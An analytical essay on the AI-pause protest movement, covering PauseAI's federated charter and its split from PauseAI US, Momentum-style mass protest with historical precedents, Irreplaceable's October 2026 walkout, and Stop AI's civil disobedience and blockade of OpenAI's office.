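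In September 2025, PauseAI had just over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. That month it advertised four paid jobs, including leaders for the British and French chapters, which a grant from the Future of Life Institute helped pay for. In December, Maxime Fournes, the head of the French chapter, became chief executive, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

Fournes now runs PauseAI with two paid directors, one for organizing and one for communications. A board that includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma, approves the strategy and the budget. Experienced volunteers sit by invitation on an advisory council, where they can argue against a proposal but must respect the executives' final decision. The executives also moved decisions from Discord to a written database, under the rule that anything not written down doesn't count.

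The charter followed on March 26, 2026. In it, PauseAI (2026) sorts groups by their maturity and by how much support and responsibility each receives. A local group can be an informal gathering in one city. A chapter has to show that it can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team together and uphold PauseAI's standards. The charter and PauseAI's other rules divide the work roughly like this:

| Matter | The center | Chapters and local groups |
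|---|---|---|
| Values, mission and public positions | Writes and maintains them | May add to them but not contradict them |
| New local groups | The organizing director can approve them | A country's chapter lead can approve them |
| International campaigns | Chooses the theme after consulting chapters | Adapt it and run it locally |
| Press | Takes important and national requests | Local groups pass regional requests to the national chapter |
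| Money | Offers small grants and pays some directors | Raise their own where they can |

The approval requirement is the clearest change from the older guide, under which posting a link on Discord was enough to get a group listed. Someone must now approve a new group before it gets PauseAI's resources or a place on its website. This takes the applicant some time, but it lets the central organization talk to her before she speaks for PauseAI.

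PauseAI's strongest control over its chapters is its brand license. Chapters use the name under an agreement that the center can revoke, a power no founder of Extinction Rebellion had over the activists at Canning Town. PauseAI is also arranging to control chapters' web addresses and social media accounts. A chapter that lost its license would keep its members, but newcomers searching for PauseAI would no longer find it.

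Each individual member also signs a code of conduct, which helps PauseAI show who belongs and who doesn't, for instance if someone threatens violence. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* covers events and online spaces, and asks people to "critique ideas, not people."

Da Rui and Fournes defend this mixture as a way to grow fast without letting outsiders take over. They think purely bottom-up groups are easy to capture, while purely top-down groups cost too much and lack grassroots legitimacy. They compare the federation to an octopus, whose arms contain most of its neurons and can act without waiting for the brain. They don't credit any earlier movement with the design, so its resemblance to a fix for Extinction Rebellion's system may be a coincidence.

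PauseAI's chapters are less free than the comparison suggests. The charter promises to respect their "sovereignty," but the executives choose the campaigns and can stop a chapter from using the PauseAI name. In these respects PauseAI is closer to a franchise than to a federation whose members govern the center by vote. This structure protects PauseAI well if one chapter goes astray, but if the executives did, the chapters could object, hope that the board stepped in, or leave.

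### What the chapters have done

Suppose a volunteer in Kassel wants to start a group. Once the German chapter's lead approves it, the group can use PauseAI's materials and is listed on the website. After the usual help with a first event, the group joins the monthly call, and its results go into a table of performance indicators for local groups. If the volunteer's stall at the Saturday market brings in a dozen people, the national chapter can repeat the idea in other cities. If a newspaper calls, she passes the call on. She has a lot of freedom to choose what the group does, but the national chapter can soon see whether her choices are working.

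The German chapter has used its freedom similarly. It has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, and it initiated the professors' statement, which asked for "red lines" on AI. People who would not support a pause may accept that demand.

France appears to have the strongest chapter. It has its own paid staff, in addition to the hundred-odd paying members and ten new local groups already mentioned, and da Rui and Fournes call it the first chapter to sustain itself. It collected AI safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections and turned its campaign around the G7 summit into a kit that other chapters can reuse. When the center chose jobs as the theme of an international campaign, the French chapter ran a public survey that *Le Monde* reported on and held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities. Its supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails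 to decision-makers. The center chose the subject and the chapter decided what would get attention in France, which is roughly how the federation should work.

PauseAI UK had a busy first year under a full-time organizer. Before then, the chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. By September 2025, PauseAI reported that 60 politicians from more than ten parties had signed the chapter's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The chapter then helped organize a parliamentary debate on AI safety that December. It also ran the first two PauseCons, and in February 2026 it co-organized a London march of about 300 people with groups focused on the harms AI already causes.

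The letter may have had some effect on Google. *Time*'s article about it revealed that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google could have had other reasons, though, and nobody at the company has credited the letter.

These results are better evidence for self-directed chapters than for the charter. Da Rui and Fournes say the chapters had largely planned the most visible events of early 2026 before the new leadership and structure arrived. PauseAI's first coordinated campaign across the federation, around an AI summit in India, involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. That shows the chapters can act together, though sending an email is a small thing to ask of people.

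Contact between the chapters may be just as useful. A director of PauseAI Australia describes bringing a proposal for ethical investment guidelines on AI to a meeting of national representatives. Within minutes, someone from another chapter who had worked on climate warned that companies might set up a sham standard, and gave examples from greenwashing, in which firms exaggerate how green they are. This is a small but documented case of an AI group drawing on experience from climate work. PauseAI is also considering giving every chapter the volunteer platform that its British chapter built.

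### Two organizations with one name

The hardest case for PauseAI's controls is PauseAI US, which is outside the federation and not subject to them. *Local Group Leader*, a notice for volunteers, shows that PauseAI US raises its own money and recruits its own local organizers.

Outsiders can easily miss that PauseAI US and PauseAI are separate organizations. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) calls PauseAI US a separate organization but, in the same sentence, counts it as part of PauseAI's global movement. PauseAI added to the confusion in early 2026, when its website gave PauseAI US as an example of the national organizations in its network. Both groups also run conferences called PauseCon.

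In their post, da Rui and Fournes described PauseAI US only as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. One commenter argued that PauseAI and PauseAI US share credit and blame whatever their legal status, and that no disclaimer would change this without a new name. Another objected that PauseAI was asking for money without explaining how closely the two groups had worked together at the start.

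They disagree about the approach. Leaders of PauseAI US tell people at AI companies, publicly and by name, that their work is morally wrong. Its development director defended this under the same post, saying that people who join these companies otherwise hear almost nothing but praise. Another employee said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by an attendee at the group's Washington conference, describes being impressed by this congressional outreach and wanting to see more of it.

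Later in 2026, PauseAI formally withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's current leadership. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, quotes its reasons. PauseAI endorses criticism of harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also told US supporters that it looked forward to working with them.

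Some people in the discussion welcomed the split. One had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI endorsed the American group's tone, and said others had felt the same. Several thought the association had made it harder for PauseAI to raise money.

Others thought PauseAI had defined nonviolence too broadly. They argued that judging people's character is a normal part of holding them to account and doesn't breach nonviolence. One warned that if AI causes a disaster, much of the public will be angrier than PauseAI US has ever been, so a movement that excludes harsh critics would exclude many of the people it needs. A few saw a use for both a conciliatory group and a confrontational one. Having both would work better if the public could tell them apart.

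Both sides have a point, but they are mostly answering different questions. It is hard to settle whether harsh criticism helps, but easier to decide whether two groups with opposite views on it should share a name. Each group's tone undercuts the other's strategy, and a person who sees "PauseAI" on a placard will not have read a disavowal on a forum.

Commenters proposed that either PauseAI US or PauseAI change its name. If PauseAI did, it would lose the recognition it has built since 2023, and one commenter worried that the change would reward the conduct PauseAI objects to. A license for the name, signed at the start, would have avoided this choice, but PauseAI adopted its charter almost three years after its founding, when PauseAI US was already well established.

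### Holding chapters without paying them

Funding chapters gives a central organization regular contact with them as well as influence over them. Under PauseAI's *Volunteer Stipends*, the global leadership decides who gets a stipend, and the chapter may have to sign an agreement first. Recipients must attend monthly meetings, which unpaid volunteers can more easily skip.

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and the center used to pay all of it. Under the federated model, national chapters become separate legal entities and raise their own money. The center promised to fund the British chapter only until the middle of 2026. The French chapter already pays its own staff and is known by a French name, PauseIA, so it would lose less than most by leaving. The center has less financial hold on a chapter when the chapter succeeds or the center runs short of money. PauseAI had expected its money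 to run out in October 2026. Fournes wrote that a donation should extend this by about two months, and that the last resort was to return to a volunteer-driven structure.

A central organization with little money can still help its chapters. When someone proposes a new national group, PauseAI promises to contact everyone from that country who has already signed up. This costs almost nothing, and it is worth more to a new chapter than a small grant, because finding the first ten people is often the hardest part. Chapters that want a steady supply of recruits therefore have a good reason to keep to the charter.

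Enforcing the charter is harder when a chapter no longer cares. Someone has to notice the breach, decide what to do and perhaps pay a lawyer in another country. A volunteer committee whose membership changes from meeting to meeting would probably put this off. Control of the web addresses and social media accounts would help most, because an administrator can withdraw them in minutes without going to court. PauseAI had not finished bringing them under its control when da Rui and Fournes described the plan.

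## The case for mass protest timed to public events

Some protest movements have grown mostly within a few weeks, while a federation adds chapters a few at a time. In the spring of 1963, civil rights leaders in Birmingham, Alabama, were running short of adults willing to go to jail, so they let schoolchildren march. The police turned dogs and fire hoses on them, and newspapers around the world printed the photographs. In the ten weeks after Birmingham's business leaders agreed to desegregate, the Justice Department counted 758 demonstrations in 186 cities, which took place without anyone coaching every participant individually.

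Advocates of mass protest conclude that a group should prepare for sudden surges in public involvement and try to trigger them. One accident or resignation could mobilize more people in a week than an AI safety group does in two years of building chapters. Preparation matters because most of those people will stop participating if they find nothing to join.

### The Englers and Momentum

Mark Engler, a writer, and his brother Paul, an organizer, make this case in *This Is an Uprising* (2016). They begin with an old disagreement about how to organize. Saul Alinsky, who organized Chicago neighborhoods from the 1930s, worked through churches and local leaders to build lasting organizations that won small, concrete demands. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that poor people had won most through disruption during rare periods of unrest, and that organizers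 who spent those periods signing up members had wasted them.

The Englers think both sides are partly right. Disruption can quickly change what the public thinks is possible, but the crowds disperse. Organizations last, but they tend to ask only for what already looks winnable.

The phrase "moment of the whirlwind" comes from Nicholas von Hoffman, one of Alinsky's organizers. In 1961 he helped arrange a Chicago meeting with some of the Freedom Riders, who had ridden buses through the South to challenge segregation. Far more people came than he expected. He told Alinsky that they should set aside their usual methods because, for the moment, they were guiding a movement rather than building an organization, and Alinsky agreed.

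The Englers' main example of combining the two approaches is Otpor, a Serbian student movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Otpor had no single leader for the police to arrest. It gave its branches a clenched-fist symbol and a few rules, ran courses for newcomers and let the branches plan their own pranks and protests.

Momentum-driven organizing is an attempt to turn this combination into a teachable method. It prepares a group to set off sudden surges of mass protest and then absorb them. Paul Engler and several other organizers began teaching it around 2014 in a training programme called Momentum. They had the recent example of Occupy Wall Street, which spread from a New York park to hundreds of cities in the autumn of 2011 and faded within months after police cleared its camps.

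Momentum teaches a cycle:

1. **Front-loading.** Before the launch, a small group settles the movement's story, strategy and rules. Nobody will have time to supervise thousands of newcomers later, so the founders try to give every local team the same instructions in advance. Trainers call these the movement's DNA.
2. **Escalation.** The group's protests become more disruptive or ask more of the people in them. Disruption makes a protest hard to ignore, and a visible sacrifice, such as going to jail, gives bystanders a reason to sympathize.
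3. **A trigger event.** Something happens in public that suddenly makes many people willing to act. It may be an accident or a scandal, or one of the group's own protests.
4. **Absorption.** The group turns the people who arrive during the surge into lasting members. It relies on mass trainings, because one-on-one calls would take too long.
5. **Repetition.** Interest falls after the peak, but the group should be larger than it was before. It uses its new members to start again.

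The Englers also judge protests by different standards from Alinsky's. In 1930 Gandhi led a march to the sea to make salt in defiance of a British tax. A year later he settled for few concessions, even on salt, but the campaign had persuaded many Indians that British rule could end. The Englers count it as a success because it changed public opinion and drew huge numbers of people into the struggle. They value mass participation partly because of a claim that campaigns almost never lose when 3.5 percent of the population is actively involved.

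This standard is reasonable, but it makes failure easy to explain away. Any group whose protest wins nothing can still claim to have shifted the debate. To check that claim, the group would need polls from before and after the protest, or at least a count of how many first-time protesters came back.

### How Sunrise used the method

About a dozen young climate organizers designed the Sunrise Movement with Momentum's help and launched it in 2017. Several had campaigned to make universities sell their fossil fuel shares. The group agreed on a story in which young people wanted good jobs and a livable climate, and politicians who took fossil fuel money stood in the way. They planned around the 2018 and 2020 elections. Under their principles, any three people could act in Sunrise's name, and members were to ask each other for advice, not permission.

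In November 2018, a week after the Democrats won the House of Representatives, about 200 Sunrise activists occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become speaker. They wanted a committee to draft a Green New Deal, a large program of public spending on clean energy and jobs. Police arrested 51 of them. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat in Congress, came to support them, and the sit-in became national news.

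Sunrise timed its sit-in well. The Democrats were deciding what to do with their majority, and a month earlier a United Nations panel had published an alarming report on 1.5 degrees of warming. But the sit-in also depended for attention on Ocasio-Cortez, who was already the most famous new member of Congress. Without her, an equally well-planned protest might have received only a few paragraphs of press coverage.

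In December more than 1,000 people came to the Capitol for a second protest, and police arrested 143. Sunrise grew from a small number of hubs, its local groups, before the first sit-in to more than 400 two years later.

The sit-in's direct results were modest. Pelosi revived a House committee on climate but gave it no power to write laws, and Congress never passed the Green New Deal resolution that Ocasio-Cortez introduced. But Sunrise gained influence among Democrats. Its executive director, Varshini Prakash, helped write climate recommendations for Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, and in 2022 Congress approved about $370 billion for energy and climate. Many other people worked on that law, though Democratic candidates were promising more on climate in 2020 than they had before the sit-in.

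In a pair of essays called *Understanding Sunrise* (2022), William Lawrence and Dyanna Jaye, two of Sunrise's founders, credited front-loading with helping Sunrise grow quickly and act together. But the founders' plan ran only to the 2020 election, and Sunrise's members had no established way to decide on the next plan. Lawrence and Jaye also thought that Sunrise had been much better at attracting people than at developing them.

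Both faults follow from the method. Front-loading keeps a fast-growing movement together because newcomers accept what the founders have already decided, but this gives newcomers no practice at making decisions. A student who joined a hub in 2019 inherited a strategy that a dozen strangers had written two years earlier. When the pandemic stopped mass gatherings in March 2020, the strategy no longer fitted, and she had no vote on a replacement. When a few hundred new hubs form in a year, most of their members also learn organizing from people who joined a month before them.

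Sunrise changed its strategy in October 2025, announcing that it would put opposing the Trump administration ahead of any single issue (Bravender, 2025, *Climate group broadens its scope*). Its executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, told supporters that movements would lose if they "stay siloed in single issues." That decision helps explain why a climate group would join a protest about AI a year later.

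### What the nuclear freeze did and won

Irreplaceable modeled its October 2026 walkout on the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which predates Momentum by three decades. The freeze campaign spent two years winning local votes before its rally filled Central Park, whereas most of Sunrise's local groups formed after its famous protest.

Lovely points out that the first ballot questions passed in Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan had carried, which suggested that Randall Forsberg's idea could appeal to both parties. In March 1982, about 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze. An organizer could show a member of Congress these results as proof that voters in a particular district cared.

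The campaign also had institutions behind it. In his history *Freeze!*, Henry Maar judges that religious groups were the movement's most important backers, and Lovely adds retired admirals, labor unions and balanced-budget advocates to the list of supporters. Someone who became frightened of nuclear war in 1982 could often hear about the freeze at her own church, so the campaign didn't need to create a place for her to go.

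The Reagan administration provided the trigger events for the nuclear disarmament movement. One defense official said that the United States could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everybody would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around." Organizers then scheduled a march in New York for June 12, 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament in the city. About a million people walked to Central Park.

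That November, voters approved freeze measures in every state that considered one except Arizona, eight of nine in all. But the House had defeated a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, and in May 1983 it passed only a weakened, nonbinding version, by 278 to 149. The Senate voted it down that autumn. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

The campaign therefore never won what it asked for, and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union got worse before they improved. In November 1983, seventeen months after the march, the United States began placing new missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on them. The two countries signed the treaty abolishing that class of missile in December 1987. Irreplaceable's walkout page gives a different account, in which a million people fill Central Park and then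 "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink."

Historians disagree about how much the freeze contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives it a good deal of credit. He points out that in April 1982, when the freeze was gaining support in Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had seen the campaign as a threat to its weapons program and to Reagan's re-election.

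Paul Lettow gives more credit to Reagan himself, arguing in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons long before the campaign existed. Other historians give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and offered concessions that no earlier Soviet leader would have made. The political scientist David Meyer studied the movement within the United States and found that the freeze lost much of its force when members of Congress embraced it in a diluted form.

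These accounts conflict less than they seem to. There is fairly good evidence that the freeze campaign changed how Reagan talked and made new weapons harder to fund. The evidence that it produced the 1987 treaty is much weaker, because Gorbachev's arrival would have opened the way to some agreement even without the marches. The precedent is still encouraging for an AI group because it suggests that a mass campaign can worry an unsympathetic president within two years. But the campaign may also need a willing government on the other side, which protesters in New York could not provide.

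### PauseAI's rapid response

PauseAI has the best-documented link to the Englers, because da Rui and Fournes cite the Englers' concept of the whirlwind in PauseAI's strategy. PauseAI also built a system for responding quickly to AI news, and used it when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

Volunteers need a system like this because they have limited time. Suppose a company announces a new model. A chapter leader with a job has about two days to understand what is new about it, decide what to ask for, write to her members and find a reporter before the press loses interest. If the central organization has already prepared the explanation and the message, she can send them during her lunch break. PauseAI can prepare for a release without knowing the date, since companies release new models regularly.

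Still, a model release may not be a trigger event in the Englers' sense. It makes people who already worry about AI want to act, while most others see a product launch. Rapid response can then be useful for mobilizing existing supporters to send more letters, but it doesn't bring in anyone new. PauseAI could check whether releases bring in new people by counting how many took their first action in the week after a release and how many of them took a second one.

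The system also depends on headquarters, which was short of money in 2026. A chapter can run a street stall on its own, but it would find it much harder to arrange protests in a dozen other countries on the same day.

There is no documented case of an AI safety group taking Momentum's training. Individual organizers, especially those from the climate movement, may have taken it in earlier jobs. Extinction Rebellion's founders also drew on momentum-driven organizing, so Stop AI, which named Extinction Rebellion as an inspiration, may have picked up parts of the method indirectly.

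### The October 2026 walkout

Another of 350.org's founders, Phil Aroneanu, runs Irreplaceable. Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026), a notice for a public talk, identifies him as the group's executive director. He has spent two decades on climate and democracy campaigns, including at the American Civil Liberties Union. He and Jon Warnow each took charge of an American AI group in 2026.

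The notice also shows that Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's leader, was in direct contact with Garrison Lovely, the main advocate of the nuclear freeze as a model. The talk on September 23 paired the two, and Lovely's article recommending the model appeared two days later. Either of them could have thought of the freeze comparison first, or both could have taken it from somebody else.

Irreplaceable had a promising event to organize around. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." The next day Senator Chris Murphy urged people to read a warning about the AI race. Within a week Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. Irreplaceable put their words at the top of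 its page and asked people to walk out of work and class on October 20, six weeks after Coxon's statement.

The walkout was a distributed event, much like 350.org's first day of action. A later version of Irreplaceable's page invited any visitor to host a new walkout, and by then the list of partner organizations had grown from 18 to 22. Chapters of Sunrise, one of the partners, already had some experience with the subject. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes an earlier Sunrise protest in which data centers and lost jobs were minor themes. Police have also arrested Sunrise activists at OpenAI's Washington office.

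Activists rallied in 50 cities and on campuses, but the crowds that reporters counted were small:

| Place | What organizers planned | Who came |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | A rally outside OpenAI's office | About two dozen people |
| Boston | A rally at the State House with students from seven universities | Dozens of people |
| SUNY Purchase, New York | A campus walkout | Dozens of students |

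Boston looked the most promising beforehand. Boston 25 News (2026), in *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, reported that organizers expected students from MIT, Harvard and five other universities, and that the Massachusetts AI Action Network, a local group, was sponsoring the event. Professors also planned to join (Adame, *‘It’s a black box’*, 2026). At the rally, the president of the state's largest teachers' union told the crowd that schools "are not feeding troughs for AI investors" (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally*, 2026). A union president can reach far more people than a rally of that size can, so his presence may have been worth more than another hundred students.

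The national total is uncertain. If the average site drew between 25 and 60 people, 50 sites would have drawn between 1,250 and 3,000. One large rally elsewhere could raise that considerably, but even a total of 10,000 would be 1 percent of the crowd in Central Park.

But the Central Park march is an unfair standard for a two-month-old organization. A better comparison is the march against nuclear power that drew at least 65,000 people to Washington 39 days after the accident at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island nuclear plant began on March 28, 1979. Irreplaceable had about the same amount of time and probably drew a small fraction of that number.

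After the accident, opponents of nuclear power had two advantages over AI protesters. More than 100,000 people had fled their homes near the reactor, whereas the September warnings were only statements, made by people whose companies went on building AI. Opponents of nuclear power also had local groups that had been fighting particular plants for years. As recently as June 2025, Waging Nonviolence wrote of AI that "there is no movement holding it to account." Compared with that, finding hosts in 50 places 16 months later was real progress.

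Students joined the "AI freeze" walkout for different reasons. At SUNY Purchase, Ryan Dolinsky, who studies mathematics and computer science, worried about entry-level coding jobs, and another student worried that people were losing the ability to write, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). Addressing either concern wouldn't require a freeze. How such a range of worries affects the warning about extinction is a separate problem.

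No freeze followed the walkout. The main political success on Irreplaceable's page came before it, in early September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The walkout's most valuable result was probably its list of hosts, who had each picked a place, invited people and stood up in front of them, which is more than most supporters do. Humans in Control, another partner, offered them a next step 25 days later with its day of local presentations. If many hosts gave presentations, the walkout worked as recruitment even though few people came.

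### A plan for 2030 and a demand for now

The protesters carried signs with Irreplaceable's demand for a freeze now, but its plan would put binding rules on the books by January 1, 2030. In 2027, Irreplaceable would agree on a federal agenda with unions, parents, teachers and faith leaders. It would press every candidate to endorse that agenda in 2028, then push a new president and Congress to act in their first hundred days in 2029. Members of Congress who sided with the industry would face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall."

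This schedule makes political sense because a new president has the most influence in the first months. It resembles Sunrise's original plan, which was also built around elections, though Irreplaceable does not credit Sunrise for it. Irreplaceable has avoided one of Sunrise's mistakes by planning past election day.

The plan calls for "bringing millions of people into the fight" in 2026, but it has no way to use a surge. It lacks an equivalent of Momentum's absorption stage, in which trainers are ready to teach a crowd how to run a local group. If a frightening AI accident happened in the middle of 2027, Irreplaceable would still be negotiating an agenda with its partners, and would have to choose between finishing the negotiations and leading the protests. An example from two months ago suggests that the group can call a protest in six weeks but cannot yet make it large.

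### Whether the groups could absorb a surge

A group that times its protests to trigger events will not have to wait long for another chance, because the AI industry produces alarming news more often than almost any other industry. Companies release new models every few months, researchers resign publicly, and governments schedule summits long in advance.

But frequent triggers are of little use to a group that can't keep the people they bring. Suppose a group starts with 1,000 members and each surge brings five newcomers for every existing member. If the group keeps 5 percent of the newcomers, it has about 1,950 members after three surges. If it keeps 20 percent, it has 8,000. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out anyone who quits between surges, but the difference shows why the Momentum cycle emphasizes absorption so heavily.

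PauseAI would not cope with a big surge of newcomers using its current methods. It gets around 200 applications a month, offers newcomers a personal call and already struggles to keep up. If an accident brought 20,000 applications, calling everyone at a rate of 200 a month would take more than eight years. Mass trainings could reach all 20,000 in about 14 weeks if 30 local groups each trained 50 people every weekend. But each group would need people able to teach 50 strangers at a time, and PauseAI should train those people before an accident happens.

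The groups' partners could take in some of the newcomers. National Nurses United has members, meeting places and paid organizers, as the churches did in 1982. A nurse who became frightened of AI could join a committee at her own hospital instead of waiting for a call from a volunteer in another state. That would solve the problem of space, but the committee would probably spend more time on AI in hospitals than on extinction.

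A harder problem is that nobody can choose the next big trigger. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, frightened Americans asked why their own country was behind rather than calling for a halt to the missile race. If a foreign government used AI to shut down an American power grid, many voters might react the same way and demand faster development at home. A group would have some chance of changing their minds if it had already explained to its neighbors why a race makes such attacks more likely, but if it started on the day of the blackout, it would have to compete with everyone else's explanations.

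Advocates of waiting for a major public event to set off mass protest also assume that people will be able to act afterwards. People could do so after the Three Mile Island accident, which frightened millions but killed nobody. The groups hope for a similar warning about AI, but the disaster they fear most would leave nobody alive to protest.

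## The case for civil disobedience and training for it

Stop AI's founders wanted to act before a disaster happened. They thought holding a sign on the sidewalk was an oddly mild response to a technology that may soon kill everyone, and that passersby might conclude the protesters didn't believe their own warning. At a Stop AI press conference in 2026, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable, compared the AI companies to gunmen. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* quotes him complaining that people are expected to "lie down and take it."

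The founders turned to civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law for a cause and accepting the legal consequences. It overlaps with nonviolent direct action, which is protest through peaceful physical intervention, such as a sit-in or blockade, whether legal or not. Advocates expect going to jail to show that a protester is serious because it is a sacrifice. Wynd Kaufmyn, the organizer on trial when Krueger spoke, said she was willing to accept the consequences and was "just focused on getting the message out."

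Some activists also value disruption for its own sake. *Alistair's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows Martin Luther King Jr.'s argument that protest should create enough tension to force a community to confront an issue. The post lists tactics that AI protesters might copy, mostly from British climate groups, from picketing offices to sabotaging AI computing infrastructure.

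The argument from proportion sets no limit on tactics, because a threat to everyone's life would seem to justify sabotage as easily as trespass. Stop AI gives a practical reason for staying nonviolent. It says on its website, quoted in an UnHerd essay (Morgan, 2026), that nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate. But activists who choose tactics by what works have to judge an arrest, like a letter to a senator, by whether it works.

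### What the training teaches

James Lawson, a divinity student who had studied Gandhi's methods in India, ran the best-known American course in nonviolent action. From the autumn of 1959 he held weekly workshops in a Nashville church basement for students who wanted to desegregate the city's lunch counters. They studied the history and reasoning behind nonviolence, then rehearsed sit-ins. Some students sat in a row as if at a counter while others played white attackers, who shouted racial insults, blew smoke in their faces and pulled them off their chairs. The students learned to curl up to protect their heads and to put their bodies between an attacker and a friend.

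Small groups tried this in late 1959 by asking for service at two department stores and leaving when the staff refused. The sit-ins began on February 13, 1960, with about 124 students. John Lewis and Bernard LaFayette, two of Lawson's students, wrote down rules of conduct. Protesters were not to strike back or curse. They had to sit straight, face the counter, refer questions to their group's leader, and keep store entrances and aisles clear.

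Two weeks later, white youths beat the protesters, and the police arrested about 80 students. Whenever officers took one group away, another sat down in its place, which would have been very hard to improvise. After a boycott added to the pressure, six stores began serving Black customers on May 10.

Rehearsal also lets organizers see which volunteers might hit back. In Birmingham in 1963, King's organization asked volunteers to sign a pledge of conduct and gave other work, such as driving or typing, to people it judged unready to march.

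American opponents of nuclear power later built their protests from affinity groups, small teams that train, decide and act together. When the Clamshell Alliance occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977, it required participants to train in nonviolence and belong to an affinity group. About 2,000 people took part, and the police arrested 1,414. In each group, some members risked arrest while others stayed free to call lawyers and collect people from jail. Because members know one another, they can also notice when one of them is close to panicking, and a stranger who urges violence has nobody to vouch for him.

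Extinction Rebellion's *Prepare for Action*, a guide for people running its current course, fits the training into 90 minutes:

| Part of the course | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Welcome, the group's background and its code of conduct | 10 |
| Civil disobedience, direct action and the reasons for nonviolence | 26 |
| Injustice, oppression and the police | 13 |
| Break | 5 |
| Resistance and the global emergency | 3 |
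| Skills for taking part in an action or supporting one | 14 |
| Support during an action | 2 |
| Legal resources | 4 |
| The cycle of an action, and practice at making decisions | 8 |
| Closing exercise and questions | 5 |

The longest part of the training includes an exercise called a spectrum line. A facilitator describes a protest that changes in three steps, and participants move along a line to show how violent they think each version is. The people who disagree most explain their views before the group hears Extinction Rebellion's definition of violence. Beginners therefore learn, before they face police at a protest, that their companions may mean something different by "nonviolent."

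Participants also practice calming an angry person. They work in pairs, swap roles after two minutes, and can talk about the problem instead if role-play upsets them. In the decision exercise, groups of about six consider a proposal almost silently, using hand signals, because police or guards may be close enough to overhear.

A few minutes of role-play can show trainees what de-escalation looks like, but a trainer can't tell from it whether they would stay calm through an hour of abuse. The short course makes some sense for British climate protesters, who usually expect to be arrested but not beaten. It is also easy to copy, because Extinction Rebellion publishes the training video and lets anyone use it. An AI group could run the course within a week and pay only for a room.

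### Stop AI's blockades

Stop AI followed Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil in using blockades where protesters stay to face the police. It also held ordinary protests, including one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in January 2025 that it advertised as "LEGAL", promising not to block the road or the entrance. Eighteen people went.

Six weeks later, on February 22, members chained and padlocked the office's front door and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's press release, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, gives the prosecution's account. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. Because it was a Saturday, the blockade probably kept few people from their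 work.

The Nashville students would have broken their own rules by chaining a door, since they had to leave entrances clear. Anyone watching their sit-ins could also see what they were asking for, because a Black student sitting at a whites-only counter was doing what she wanted the right to do. A passerby who sees a chained door at OpenAI can tell that someone is angry with the company, but needs a banner or a speech to learn what the protesters want.

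Like Lawson's students, Stop AI's members met every week. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* lists meetings on Wednesday evenings at a sports bar in San Francisco and Sunday evenings at a pub in Berkeley. These places were better suited to meeting newcomers than to practicing how to respond when dragged off a chair. There is no public record that the people at OpenAI's door had trained together, assigned roles or turned away anyone who seemed likely to lose control.

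In early 2026, Kaufmyn told Morgan that some members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring Stop AI. Stop AI was then trying to repair its internal culture, after one of its founders allegedly assaulted a colleague and then disappeared. Extinction Rebellion is known for what it calls "regenerative culture," which encourages activists to look after one another. The mentoring is the closest thing to borrowed training, but nothing in Kaufmyn's account suggests that it included rehearsals for blockades.

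*הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet, says that Kaufmyn had protested for decades, including against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America. Organizers of the large anti-nuclear blockades near San Francisco in the early 1980s used affinity groups and trained participants, so she may have learned the method there. But any training she had would not prepare the people protesting with her. They stayed peaceful that day, but no crowd attacked them.

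### The trial

Stop AI wanted a trial, where it said a jury of ordinary people would, for the first time, have to consider whether AI might cause human extinction. In November 2025, a defense investigator walked onstage in San Francisco during a public talk by OpenAI's Sam Altman and handed him a subpoena, which a court quashed the following month.

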